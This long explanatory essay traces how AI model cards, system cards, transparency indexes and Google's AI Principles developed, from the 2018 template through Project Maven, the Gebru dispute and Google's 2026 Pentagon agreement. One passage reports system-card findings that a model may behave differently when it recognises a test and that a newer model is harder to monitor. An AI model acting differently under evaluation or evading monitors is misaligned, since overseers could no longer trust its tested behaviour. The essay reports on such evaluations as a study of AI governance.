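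OpenAI cited writings from both communities when it warned that widely used AI systems could fix ideologies and worldviews in place until nobody could contest them. The four works it cited included *Stochastic Parrots*, Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism.

ARC's test also introduced a different standard of evidence. Measuring an error rate for a group requires many ordinary cases, but someone testing for replication is looking for something that has never happened, and a single success would be alarming. The tester therefore wants the model with few safeguards, to learn what it can do at its worst. OpenAI often described an early version of GPT-4 for that purpose.

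In 2024 OpenAI made such tests a regular part of its system cards. The GPT-4o card includes evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier safety framework, and reports outside assessments of how well the model could act on its own.

### System cards in 2026

Mitchell and colleagues recommended that a model card be one or two pages long. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Its successor has more than 200, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz tells newcomers that system cards describe a new model's safety, alignment and welfare (whether the model has interests of its own that deserve protection), but he does not mention intended use or performance across groups.

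Comparing companies by page count would be misleading because Google DeepMind puts much of its safety testing in separate reports. The opening summaries are easier to compare. They show which findings a company considers most important but not how much space it gives them, so a long section on bias may well follow later.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, opens by distinguishing two versions of the same model by their safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra protections against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The July card for Claude Opus 5 begins its list of evaluations with those required by the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework. The card first reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new worrying alignment properties.

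OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, also gives alignment a prominent place in its summary. OpenAI explains how its alignment tests relate to training and warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The company had begun monitoring outside customers' use of Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever that use involved software tools. It also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol.

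Google DeepMind has stayed closer to the 2018 template. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) starts with a description of the model and says it provides essential information on limitations, safety performance and steps taken against risks. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) had announced more detail on training data, distribution and intended uses than earlier cards gave. The model cards summarise the results of tests for severe risks, and separate reports give the full results.

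One of those reports, on Gemini 3 Pro, describes how Google DeepMind assessed the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company looked for situations in which the model could give an attacker meaningful help towards severe harm, drawing on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. It called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is little historical data on such attacks. This material is very different from a table of error rates. Anthropic and OpenAI now cover existential-safety researchers' concerns in the main document, whereas Google largely covers them in a separate one.

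A longer card is not necessarily easier to check. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which compares documents from the GPT-4 card to the Gemini 3 Pro report, proposes a stricter test. An outsider should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has to rely on the company's judgement, however candid and detailed the document is.

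### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, offers a more systematic comparison. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. The researchers drew on both the datasheet and the model card when they designed the index.

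Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two team members scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Every company could then object or add information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic had 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. For the three labs compared above, the next table gives the percentage of indicators each satisfied in selected areas. It covers Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, all from 2025. Anything the companies had made public counted, not only the cards.

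| Area (number of indicators) | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired its data (12) | 25% | 33% | 8% | 31% |
| Size and content of the data (5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Computing power and its environmental cost (9) | 0% | 11% | 0% | 26% |
| Risks (5) | 60% | 20% | 60% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model (5) | 80% | 40% | 80% | 37% |
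| Rules on acceptable use (5) | 100% | 80% | 60% | 69% |

Anthropic and OpenAI were well above average on risks and safeguards but far below average on data. All three labs did fairly well on rules about acceptable use, the modern counterpart of the "Intended use" section. The index doesn't show how much they published about bias, because the 2025 edition combined what had been separate questions about unintended harms, such as bias, and deliberate misuse.

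Many companies omit even the parts of documentation that existential-safety researchers care about most. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published enough code and detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Seven companies disclosed the level of risk they would consider unacceptable.

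The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the change in transparency. The researchers replaced 55 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and revised the rest. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they deliberately raised the standard for several indicators. The set of companies also changed. Scores depend partly on effort too, since companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports the researchers wrote.

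Comparisons of what one company disclosed in each year are better evidence of a decline, and Wan and colleagues found several:

- AI21 Labs had published the size of its training data and its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but no longer did so in 2025.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. The GPT-4 system card had described how reviewers and software catch misuse and when users face suspension or a ban, whereas the o3 card has much less on this.
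- Meta used to give both the type and the number of chips it trained on, and later gave only the type. It had listed the kinds of harmful content it considered for Llama 2, but published neither a similar list nor a technical report for Llama 4.

These comparisons often involve different models, so a company may have withheld information about a new model without withdrawing anything it had already published. Readers still learn less about the model now in use.

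The companies' explanations were mostly commercial. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary. Google said that details of the training data might help someone tamper with it, that details of computing power might help competitors or attackers reconstruct the model, and that there was no standard way to report environmental impact. Wan and colleagues add that developers facing copyright lawsuits have good reason to keep quiet about their data.

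Security can be a reason for secrecy, but it doesn't explain all of it. Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to meet the index's criteria, even though that information might also help an attacker.

### Late, missing and thin cards

In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. At a summit in Seoul the previous May, the company had promised to publish its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, terms that closely resemble those of the 2018 template. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the model had been tested before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Google had still not published it when Fortune's article came out a week later.

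When the card did come out, Fortune reported that an expert on AI governance found it "meager" and "worrisome". Safety experts also criticised Meta's Llama 4 card, which was similar in length and detail. Whether a card has enough detail depends partly on what the reader is looking for. Wan and colleagues noted that the same Llama 4 card estimated training emissions at 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, while Amazon and Google published nothing comparable for their flagship models.

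OpenAI gave a different kind of explanation when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It said the model was "not a frontier model", meaning not one of the most advanced. This makes sense if documentation is meant to warn of new and dangerous abilities, which a weaker model is unlikely to add, but much less sense under the 2018 proposal, which asked for a card with every released model. A model well behind the frontier can still treat job applicants unfairly, and more people may use it because it is cheaper.

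Other companies stayed out of the transparency index or took a smaller part in it. The number that agreed to submit reports fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told Wan and colleagues that it did not consider itself an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency did not suit a business that sells to other companies, and a third that it was too busy.

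By 2026, some of the concern had shifted from missing documents to information that the public never sees. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI examined how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release and found uneven progress. It warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead companies to disclose information privately. Regulators may then know much more about a model than its customers or the people who lose jobs because of it.

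The Google and OpenAI cases also show that published documentation had become a lab norm. When reporters asked where the documents were, both companies felt they had to answer. Neither argued that developers have no duty to tell the public about their models.

### Did the original purpose shrink?

This record supports a serious objection to modern system cards, which is that companies have kept the model card's name and general form but largely lost sight of its original purpose of showing whom a model fails. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists malicious use and loss of control as the two primary categories of risk, neither of which includes discrimination. Wan and colleagues conclude that model cards and technical reports generally omit essential facts about the model itself, such as its size and design.

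The objection still partly applies to IBM, despite its excellent score. In its report to the index, IBM gave one of its Granite models 0.85 for discrimination, on a scale where higher is better. That number is an average, so it could hide very poor results for one group.

The main reply is that a general-purpose model poses different risks. A smile detector has one job, so its developer can list the people it might fail and count the mistakes. People use a large language model for legal questions, programming, homework and thousands of other tasks, many with no single correct answer, so a handful of error rates can't describe its performance. A model could also treat every group equally well and still help someone build a weapon, which a comparison by sex or skin colour wouldn't reveal. OpenAI's red teamers found that GPT-4 could sometimes save several hours of research on weapons compared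 with a search engine, though many of its answers were too vague or inaccurate to use.

This is a good argument for adding new tests, but it doesn't justify dropping the old ones. A developer can choose a few common or sensitive uses and test those, for example by asking a model to rank the same CV under different names. Mitchell and colleagues did something similar for their toxicity classifier. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI advised careful evaluation of performance across groups wherever the model informs decisions about opportunities or resources. A bank knows its own customers better than OpenAI does, but if every company that uses the model has to test it separately, some won't, and the public will rarely see the results.

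The reply also has little bearing on training data. IBM's Granite is a general-purpose language model too, and IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on data, computing power and other resources. Its rivals could fairly object that they have more to lose from disclosure. IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million and sells mainly to businesses that want such information. The companies with the largest models tend to be the most secretive about them. But this objection is commercial and would apply equally to a model with only one use.

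There is little evidence that existential-safety researchers caused the older material to shrink. Most model cards in the Hugging Face census of October 2022, which predates the GPT-4 card, already had no section on limitations or evaluation. Lawsuits and competition better explain the lack of information about training data. Tests for dangerous capabilities may still have taken staff time and attention away from tests for bias inside the large labs, but the published cards can't settle that because they don't show what work a company decided not to do.

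## How did Google's 2018 AI Principles and internal review work?

In 2018 Google published a list of AI Principles and set up a procedure for checking its products, contracts and research against them. Internal review takes place while a company can still change or drop a project, earlier than a system card, which describes a model the company has already decided to release. Google published its principles during a staff revolt over a military contract, whereas the model card came from a research paper.

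### The Project Maven protest

Project Maven was a US Department of Defense programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google won a Maven contract in September 2017 and tried to conceal its role by working through ECS Federal, a Virginia company. Executives played the contract down as worth only $9 million, although Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Google's software classified objects and people in the images and flagged some for a human analyst. Google insisted the work was "non-offensive", but the Pentagon wanted the analysis partly to bomb the Islamic State more accurately.

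Many employees learned of the contract in late February 2018. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website. More than 4,000 people eventually signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) includes excerpts from the letter. The signatories wanted Google to cancel the project and to "draft, publicize, and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

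In May about a dozen employees resigned. Several told Gizmodo (2018) that humans, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, or that Google should stay out of military work. Some also felt that executives had stopped listening to staff. Researchers outside the company organised their own letter of support. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that more than 1,000 people signed it, including Gebru, who was then at Microsoft and interviewing for a job at Google.

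Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, at first defended Maven, the company's Pentagon contract. Google held a debate about it three times in one day so that staff in different time zones could watch. According to a New York Times report quoted in Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018), Greene said that Maven did not use AI for offensive purposes. Meredith Whittaker, a Google researcher and a leader of the protest, replied that it was hard to draw a line on how the military would use the technology.

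On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. "There will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google published its AI Principles six days later.

### What Google promised

Google set seven objectives for its AI applications. Under the first six, they should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be safe, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and give people a chance to offer feedback, get an explanation and appeal. Under the seventh, Google promised to limit harmful uses of its technology. To do this, it would consider the technology's main purpose, how unusual it was, how widely people would use it, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building something for one customer.

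The company also named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help others do so
- tools for surveillance that breaks international norms
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with generally accepted principles of human rights and international law

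These exclusions left Google considerable room for judgement. Under the first, it could still go ahead with a risky project if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the harm. The second was narrower than the ban on all warfare technology that employees had demanded, and Google said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It isn't clear whether the second exclusion covered Maven. Greene could have argued that the software's main purpose was to analyse images, while Whittaker could have argued that it directly helped the military to kill people.

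The distinction between general tools and custom work soon mattered for Maven. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, confirmed that the company would not renew its Maven contract. He wrote that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's standard cloud computing service.

The human rights scholars McGregor and Ng objected to the principles almost at once, arguing in *Google's new principles on AI need to be better at protecting human rights* (2018) that companies and governments had a duty to protect those rights when they designed AI. At a Brookings Institution panel that September, *Preparing for the Ethical Dilemmas of the AI Era* (2018), the political scholar William Galston doubted that any voluntary code would last, saying that the first company to break one gains an advantage, which tempts others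 to follow. Google dropped its four exclusions in 2025, which a Business Standard column called a U-turn. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), Nolan judged that staff had little leverage over a new Pentagon contract.

### Who shaped the principles

Google dates the principles to before the protest. Its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) says the company began developing an "ethical charter" in 2017, after several years of work on fairness. A Google staff profile, *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, says Gennai co-wrote it that year with a multidisciplinary group of experts. She had founded the team that tested Google's products for fairness, and a Stanford Law School biography says she had worked on algorithmic fairness at the company since 2014. Google's own fairness specialists therefore probably shaped part of the content,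 especially the objective on unfair bias.

Accounts from spring 2018 suggest the protest played a larger role. Fortune (2018), citing Defense One, reported in April that Greene had told employees Google was drafting ethical principles and that she was sorry it had signed the Maven contract without them. By late May, Google was saying the new principles would rule out the use of AI in weapons (The Intercept, 2018). Google may have drafted principles on fairness and privacy in 2017, then finished them and added the weapons exclusion under pressure. Outsiders would need to see that draft to tell which sentences Google added because of the protest.

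The weapons exclusion also had a precedent inside the company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the agreement barred military use of the lab's technology, according to the New York Times report quoted in The Loop's *Google, the Pentagon, and weaponized AI* (2018). DeepMind's executives said they completely opposed military and surveillance work, and some of its employees joined the protest against Maven.

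The contribution of ethics researchers is harder to separate from that of other employees, because some people were both. Whittaker led a research group at Google and had co-founded the AI Now Institute. One of the first academics to sign the outside letter wrote in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018) that Google had released its principles "following our joint action". This is a participant's claim about timing and doesn't show that Google took any wording from the academics.

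Gebru did not join Google until September 2018, so she can't have helped draft the principles as an employee. Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the model card paper, had formed a small Ethical AI team there in late 2017. Gennai's profile doesn't name her co-authors on the principles, so we can't tell from it whether Mitchell was one of them. The protesting employees arguably did the most to get the principles adopted, because they made it hard for Google to go without a published policy, but executives decided what the company would promise.

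There is little sign that existential-safety researchers had a role in Google's principles or review process. Google promised to follow "best practices in AI safety research" and to test some systems in constrained environments, but "AI safety" had a broad meaning in 2018, so the phrase is weak evidence of a concern with extinction.

### How a review worked

Charina Chou, a policy lead at Google, said at the Brookings Institution that the company used the principles to assess products, deals and even research. In December 2018 Google described three groups that shared this work. A responsible innovation team carried out the first assessments. It included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, privacy advisers and lawyers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on particular technologies. A council of senior executives,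 later known as the Advanced Technology Review Council, decided the hardest cases and any that affected several products.

A one-page summary, Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. **Intake.** Any team could ask for advice. Reviewers also looked through new research papers, product ideas and other projects, and identified the principles that applied.
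2. **Analysis.** Reviewers estimated the scale of the likely benefits and harms. They compared the project with earlier decisions, much as judges use case law, and consulted specialists in areas such as security and fairness.
3. **Adjustment.** Reviewers could recommend tests, for example for unfair bias, and suggest changes to reduce the risk. If necessary they asked outside advisers.
4. **Decision.** Reviewers decided whether Google should pursue the project, or passed the case to the executive council if several products were involved. The decision could then become a precedent.

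Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* describes the review of a research group's paper on a system that needed much less data than usual to learn a new voice. Reviewers saw that the system could help people who had lost their voices through illness or surgery, but also that someone might use it to impersonate others or get past a voice-activated lock. They found the immediate risk limited because the system needed better recordings than most people could find on the internet, and listeners could still tell its output from the real speaker. Google allowed the group to publish the paper but decided not to release code or models that could learn a voice from arbitrary recordings.

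When Google later considered speech synthesis for several products, it used that case as a precedent and brought in senior technical and business staff. Google said in 2020 that the reviewers approved the technology for its products, provided that users consented and the devices had privacy and security protections. They again refused to release the models openly, this time citing deepfakes and disinformation.

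Google reported more than 100 reviews in the first six months and hundreds by the end of the first year. It said most projects complied with the principles. Others went ahead with changes. Researchers working on visual speech recognition, which identifies words from a speaker's lip movements, had to explain its benefits for disabled people and the limitations that made misuse less likely. Google Translate, which had tended to make doctors male and nurses female, began to offer both feminine and masculine versions of some words.

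All these figures and examples come from Google. The company said it had held back "a small number" of product uses but gave no total, so readers can't judge from the number of reviews how strict they were. The comparison with case law has a similar weakness, because Google published only a few cases of its own choosing, while courts usually publish their reasons and lawyers can point out when a judge treats like cases differently. Google's principles also contained no measurable limits like those developers later wrote into frontier safety frameworks, so two reviewers could read the same evidence and reach opposite decisions.

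### Decisions that cost Google business

The best-known refusal concerned facial recognition. In 2018, reviewers in Google's cloud business proposed that Google not sell a general-purpose facial recognition service that other developers could build into their own software. The executive council agreed, and Google said it would work through "important technology and policy questions" before offering one. Microsoft and Amazon had been selling such services for years, so Google gave up possible revenue to them.

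Google later released a much narrower service that recognised celebrities. Before the launch, it hired BSR, a nonprofit that advises companies on social responsibility, to assess the service's effects on human rights. It offered the service only to media customers it had vetted. Simonite reports that Mitchell and Gebru's team helped persuade Google to accept these limits. This is better evidence of ethics researchers' influence than the wording of the principles, because it connects named researchers to a specific commercial decision.

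Google also turned down work on credit scoring. A committee in the cloud business concluded in 2019 that a product built with the data and technology of the time could disadvantage people by race or gender. It reached the same conclusion when it reconsidered the question in mid-2020. A second committee, whose four senior executives all had to agree, then rejected many proposals to build such systems for individual customers. Google eventually paused all custom work on creditworthiness over this fairness concern.

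Google's AI ethics researchers could also change products outside formal review. Simonite reports that Mitchell and Gebru's team noticed Gmail's suggested replies assumed an engineer was a "he". A member of the team spoke quietly with an engineer on the product, which led Google to remove gendered pronouns from the feature. Product teams often had no engineers to spare for such work, and Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself. The Ethical AI team relied on goodwill for this kind of influence because its main job was research.

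### The external advisory council

In late March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, the group of outside experts it had promised in its six-month update. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) lists eight members, who were to meet four times that year to discuss difficult subjects such as facial recognition. They included Joanna Bryson and Luciano Floridi, both well known in AI ethics, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, and the former diplomat William Burns. Google asked the members for their perspectives but gave them no power to stop a project.

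Employees objected mainly to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, was also an awkward choice so soon after Maven. On 4 April, less than two weeks after the announcement, Google dissolved the council before it had held any of its planned meetings, saying that it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

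Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions. In 2020 it set up a quarterly meeting with academics and leaders of community nonprofits, called the Equitable AI Research Roundtable. Google's own staff still made the decisions on individual projects. Whittaker left the company in July 2019. In emails described by the AI Now Institute, she wrote that after the council collapsed, Google had told her to give up her work on AI ethics and her role at the institute if she wanted to stay. Silicon Republic reported that she also accused executives of retaliating against her for helping to organise a 2018 staff walkout over sexual harassment.

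### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

By 2020 Google was using a large language model, BERT, in its search engine. That September, 40 employees met to discuss the future of such models. Two "responsible AI" teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's team. The same month, Gebru contacted Emily Bender, and they began the paper that became *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

The paper, which Mitchell and other members of the Ethical AI team co-wrote, surveyed existing research on the energy that large models use and the biases they pick up from text on the web. It reported no new experiments. It also argued that relying on datasets too large to document was "inherently risky", as quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review. This extended the case Gebru had made for datasheets two years earlier to a technology in Google's most important product.

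Google's managers knew about the paper well before the dispute. In October Jeff Dean, the head of research, wrote to Gebru that he would "definitely learn from reading it". Marian Croak, a member of the executive review council, asked for a copy, but Gebru never got the chance to send one. In late November Megan Kacholia, an executive, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

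Gebru replied that she would remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and adopted a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave once she had made arrangements for her team. She also emailed an internal group for women in Google Brain, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because it changed nothing. The next day, Kacholia rejected her conditions and ended her employment immediately, saying parts of her email to the group were unfit for a Google manager.

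Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes that email and Dean's email to staff explaining the decision. The two accounts conflict on most of the main points.

| Point in dispute | Gebru's account | Google's account |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She told the public relations and policy staff before writing the paper, and sought comments from more than 30 researchers | The authors shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks |
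| Feedback | Google allowed her manager to read her a confidential document but would not say who had contributed to it | A team from several departments reviewed the paper, and the authors learned why it fell short |
| Quality | She answered the criticisms in detail, and Google ignored her reply | The authors overlooked newer research on saving energy and reducing bias |
| Departure | Google fired her | She resigned by setting conditions that Google would not meet |

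Both sides may be right about how much notice Google had, since Gebru could have told colleagues about the paper months earlier and still submitted it formally at the last minute. Dean acknowledged that someone at Google had approved it before the later review. His criticism of its quality is harder to accept as a full explanation, because researchers normally fix missing citations by adding them, and reviewers at the FAccT conference accepted the paper. Removing Google's name wouldn't have improved the research either, though it would have kept the company from appearing to endorse the conclusions.

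Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, reported suspicions that Google wanted to conceal ethical concerns about a key technology. Suppressing the researcher's paper would have done little to conceal them, because it mostly collected findings that others had already published. Still, criticism from Google's own experts could have embarrassed the company more than the same criticism from outsiders.

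Simonite could not establish who decided to block the paper, or why. One employee told him that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf battle with responsible AI teams that had closer ties to products. A colleague described Gebru's behaviour in internal arguments as far outside the norm, while Gebru said one such argument had forced people to notice how Google treated women. These explanations are compatible, and it isn't possible to tell from the published emails how much each one mattered.

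### Mitchell's dismissal and the new rules

Mitchell, who had led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, believed that sexism and racism had contributed to Gebru's departure. According to Simonite's sources, she used an automated script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, within three months of Gebru's departure. The company said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security policies and taken confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

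Google then put Croak in charge of a single organisation that combined dozens of teams working on responsible AI. Gennai continued to run the separate team that reviewed projects. By March 2022 the two groups together had more than 200 people, according to *Lift as you lead*, an article on Google's blog (Jana, 2022).

Google also changed how it reviewed research, and said the new process was more consistent and transparent. A source at the company told Simonite that papers on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. The process could therefore be more predictable and still give these departments more influence over what researchers publish. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, had already complained that company lawyers had altered a paper on language models to play down the problems it reported and remove references to Google's technology.

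In 2021, the executive council considered language models and decided that research could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch any such model without a full review under the AI Principles. Google thus accepted that these models needed special scrutiny, a few months after losing the two researchers who had argued for this most publicly. Google's publications don't show whether their paper influenced the council.

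The dispute did lasting damage to Google's standing among ethics researchers. FAccT's organisers dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. Samy Bengio, who had managed both women, left for Apple. In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute so that researchers could do similar work without depending on a technology company. Some editors of a new AI ethics journal called for industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their papers.

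Gebru's managers blocked her paper, and their stated objections concerned energy use, bias and her conduct. Later arguments between AI ethics and AI safety can make her departure look like an early battle between the two communities, but no published account says anyone asked her to study extinction instead. She did disagree with existential-safety researchers about priorities, and had written in 2016 that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world". The theory that her departure came from a turf battle also concerns other teams inside Google, which had closer links to its products. Maven was the closest the two communities came to a joint issue. Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* covered the academics' protest sympathetically and connected it with the campaign against autonomous weapons.

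## Did the limits on weapons and surveillance last?

Google removed the four exclusions from its AI Principles on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after adopting them. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had refused such terms in February 2026, and the Pentagon responded by cutting it off as a supplier.

### What changed in February 2025

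In 2025, Google replaced its 2018 list of things it would not build with a description of how it will manage whatever it builds. Three US senators quoted both versions in a letter to Sundar Pichai, which the Office of Senator Markey (2025) published.

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | No technologies that cause it or are likely to | Design, testing, monitoring and safeguards to "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
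| Weapons | None whose principal purpose is to injure people | No specific limit |
| Surveillance | None that violates international norms | No specific limit |
| International law and human rights | Nothing with a purpose that contravenes them | "Appropriate" oversight, due diligence and feedback to align with them |

Since Google changed the wording, a critic can no longer point to a weapon and say that the company has broken its promise. The critic would have to show that Google's oversight was inadequate, and most of the evidence for that is inside the company. Google still promises to avoid unfair bias, but it has dropped the weapons exclusion that employees had demanded.

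Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave Google's reasons in a blog post. According to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), they cited global competition for leadership in AI and increasingly complex geopolitics. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security", among other aims. They did not mention the promises Google had dropped. When the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred it to the same post.

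These are reasons to work with governments and armed forces, which Google had never ruled out. They don't explain why it also had to drop its limit on surveillance that breaks international norms. The revision came two weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended. Google may have wanted to please the new administration, but the timing alone can't prove that.

The senators complained that the new wording gave no guidance on which technologies Google would refuse to develop. They asked whether the company was already working on anything that could count as a weapon, and whether it would consult workers and affected communities about projects that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

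Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*). He said the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. The 2018 principles did include that test, both in the objective on benefiting society and in the exclusion on overall harm. But Google had listed weapons and surveillance as separate exclusions, with no exception for cases where the benefits outweighed the risk. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind until 2026, objected that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later.

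### The agreement on classified networks

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Turner writes that contractors had until 8 July to accept the language. Google's agreement became public on 27 April. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The others were OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, according to 王's *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (2026), a Chinese account of BBC interviews with Google staff.

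A press report that Turner quotes gives the main terms of Google's agreement:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Both sides agree that nobody should use the system for mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons and their choice of targets, unless people exercise "appropriate" oversight and control.
- Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions by the government.
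- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The second term resembles the limits Google dropped in 2025 but is much weaker. Experts told Nolan that it puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. It also doesn't specify who decides what oversight is "appropriate". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, concluded that Google would have to remove any safeguard in the model that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. OpenAI's contract seemed to him to rule out certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but OpenAI had published less of its text, and other clauses might undermine that guarantee.

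The word "lawful" excludes less than it might seem to. Legal experts told Nolan that current law lets US authorities buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance. The danger is less immediate for weapons. A Google DeepMind researcher told her that today's large language models are too slow and too big to run on a drone, but worried that companies would find it hard to tighten such contracts once the models improved.

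Google had continued to review projects internally, however. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been among those selected. The withdrawal followed an ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg News, whose report Turner quotes. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". Google could therefore still refuse a particular weapons project a year after deleting its rule against weapons. It has less opportunity to do so under the April agreement, because the Pentagon doesn't have to submit each use of a general-purpose model for review.

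### Why the second protest failed

More than 4,000 employees signed the letter against Maven in 2018, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2026 close to 600 signed a letter against the new agreement when word of it leaked, and the total had reached about 1,000 by early May. The signatories wanted Google to refuse all classified work. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, they included 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents who signed by name. Google signed the agreement anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

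Employees' reduced bargaining power is one likely reason. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers, and that companies now hope AI can replace engineers. She also said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, making it harder for staff to organise.

Time and information mattered too. The Maven protesters had three months to campaign against a contract that was already running, whereas in 2026 Google signed within days of the leak. Google never announced the agreement to its staff, and some didn't know about it. The number of signatures kept rising after Google made the deal, which suggests that more people would have joined earlier if they had known.

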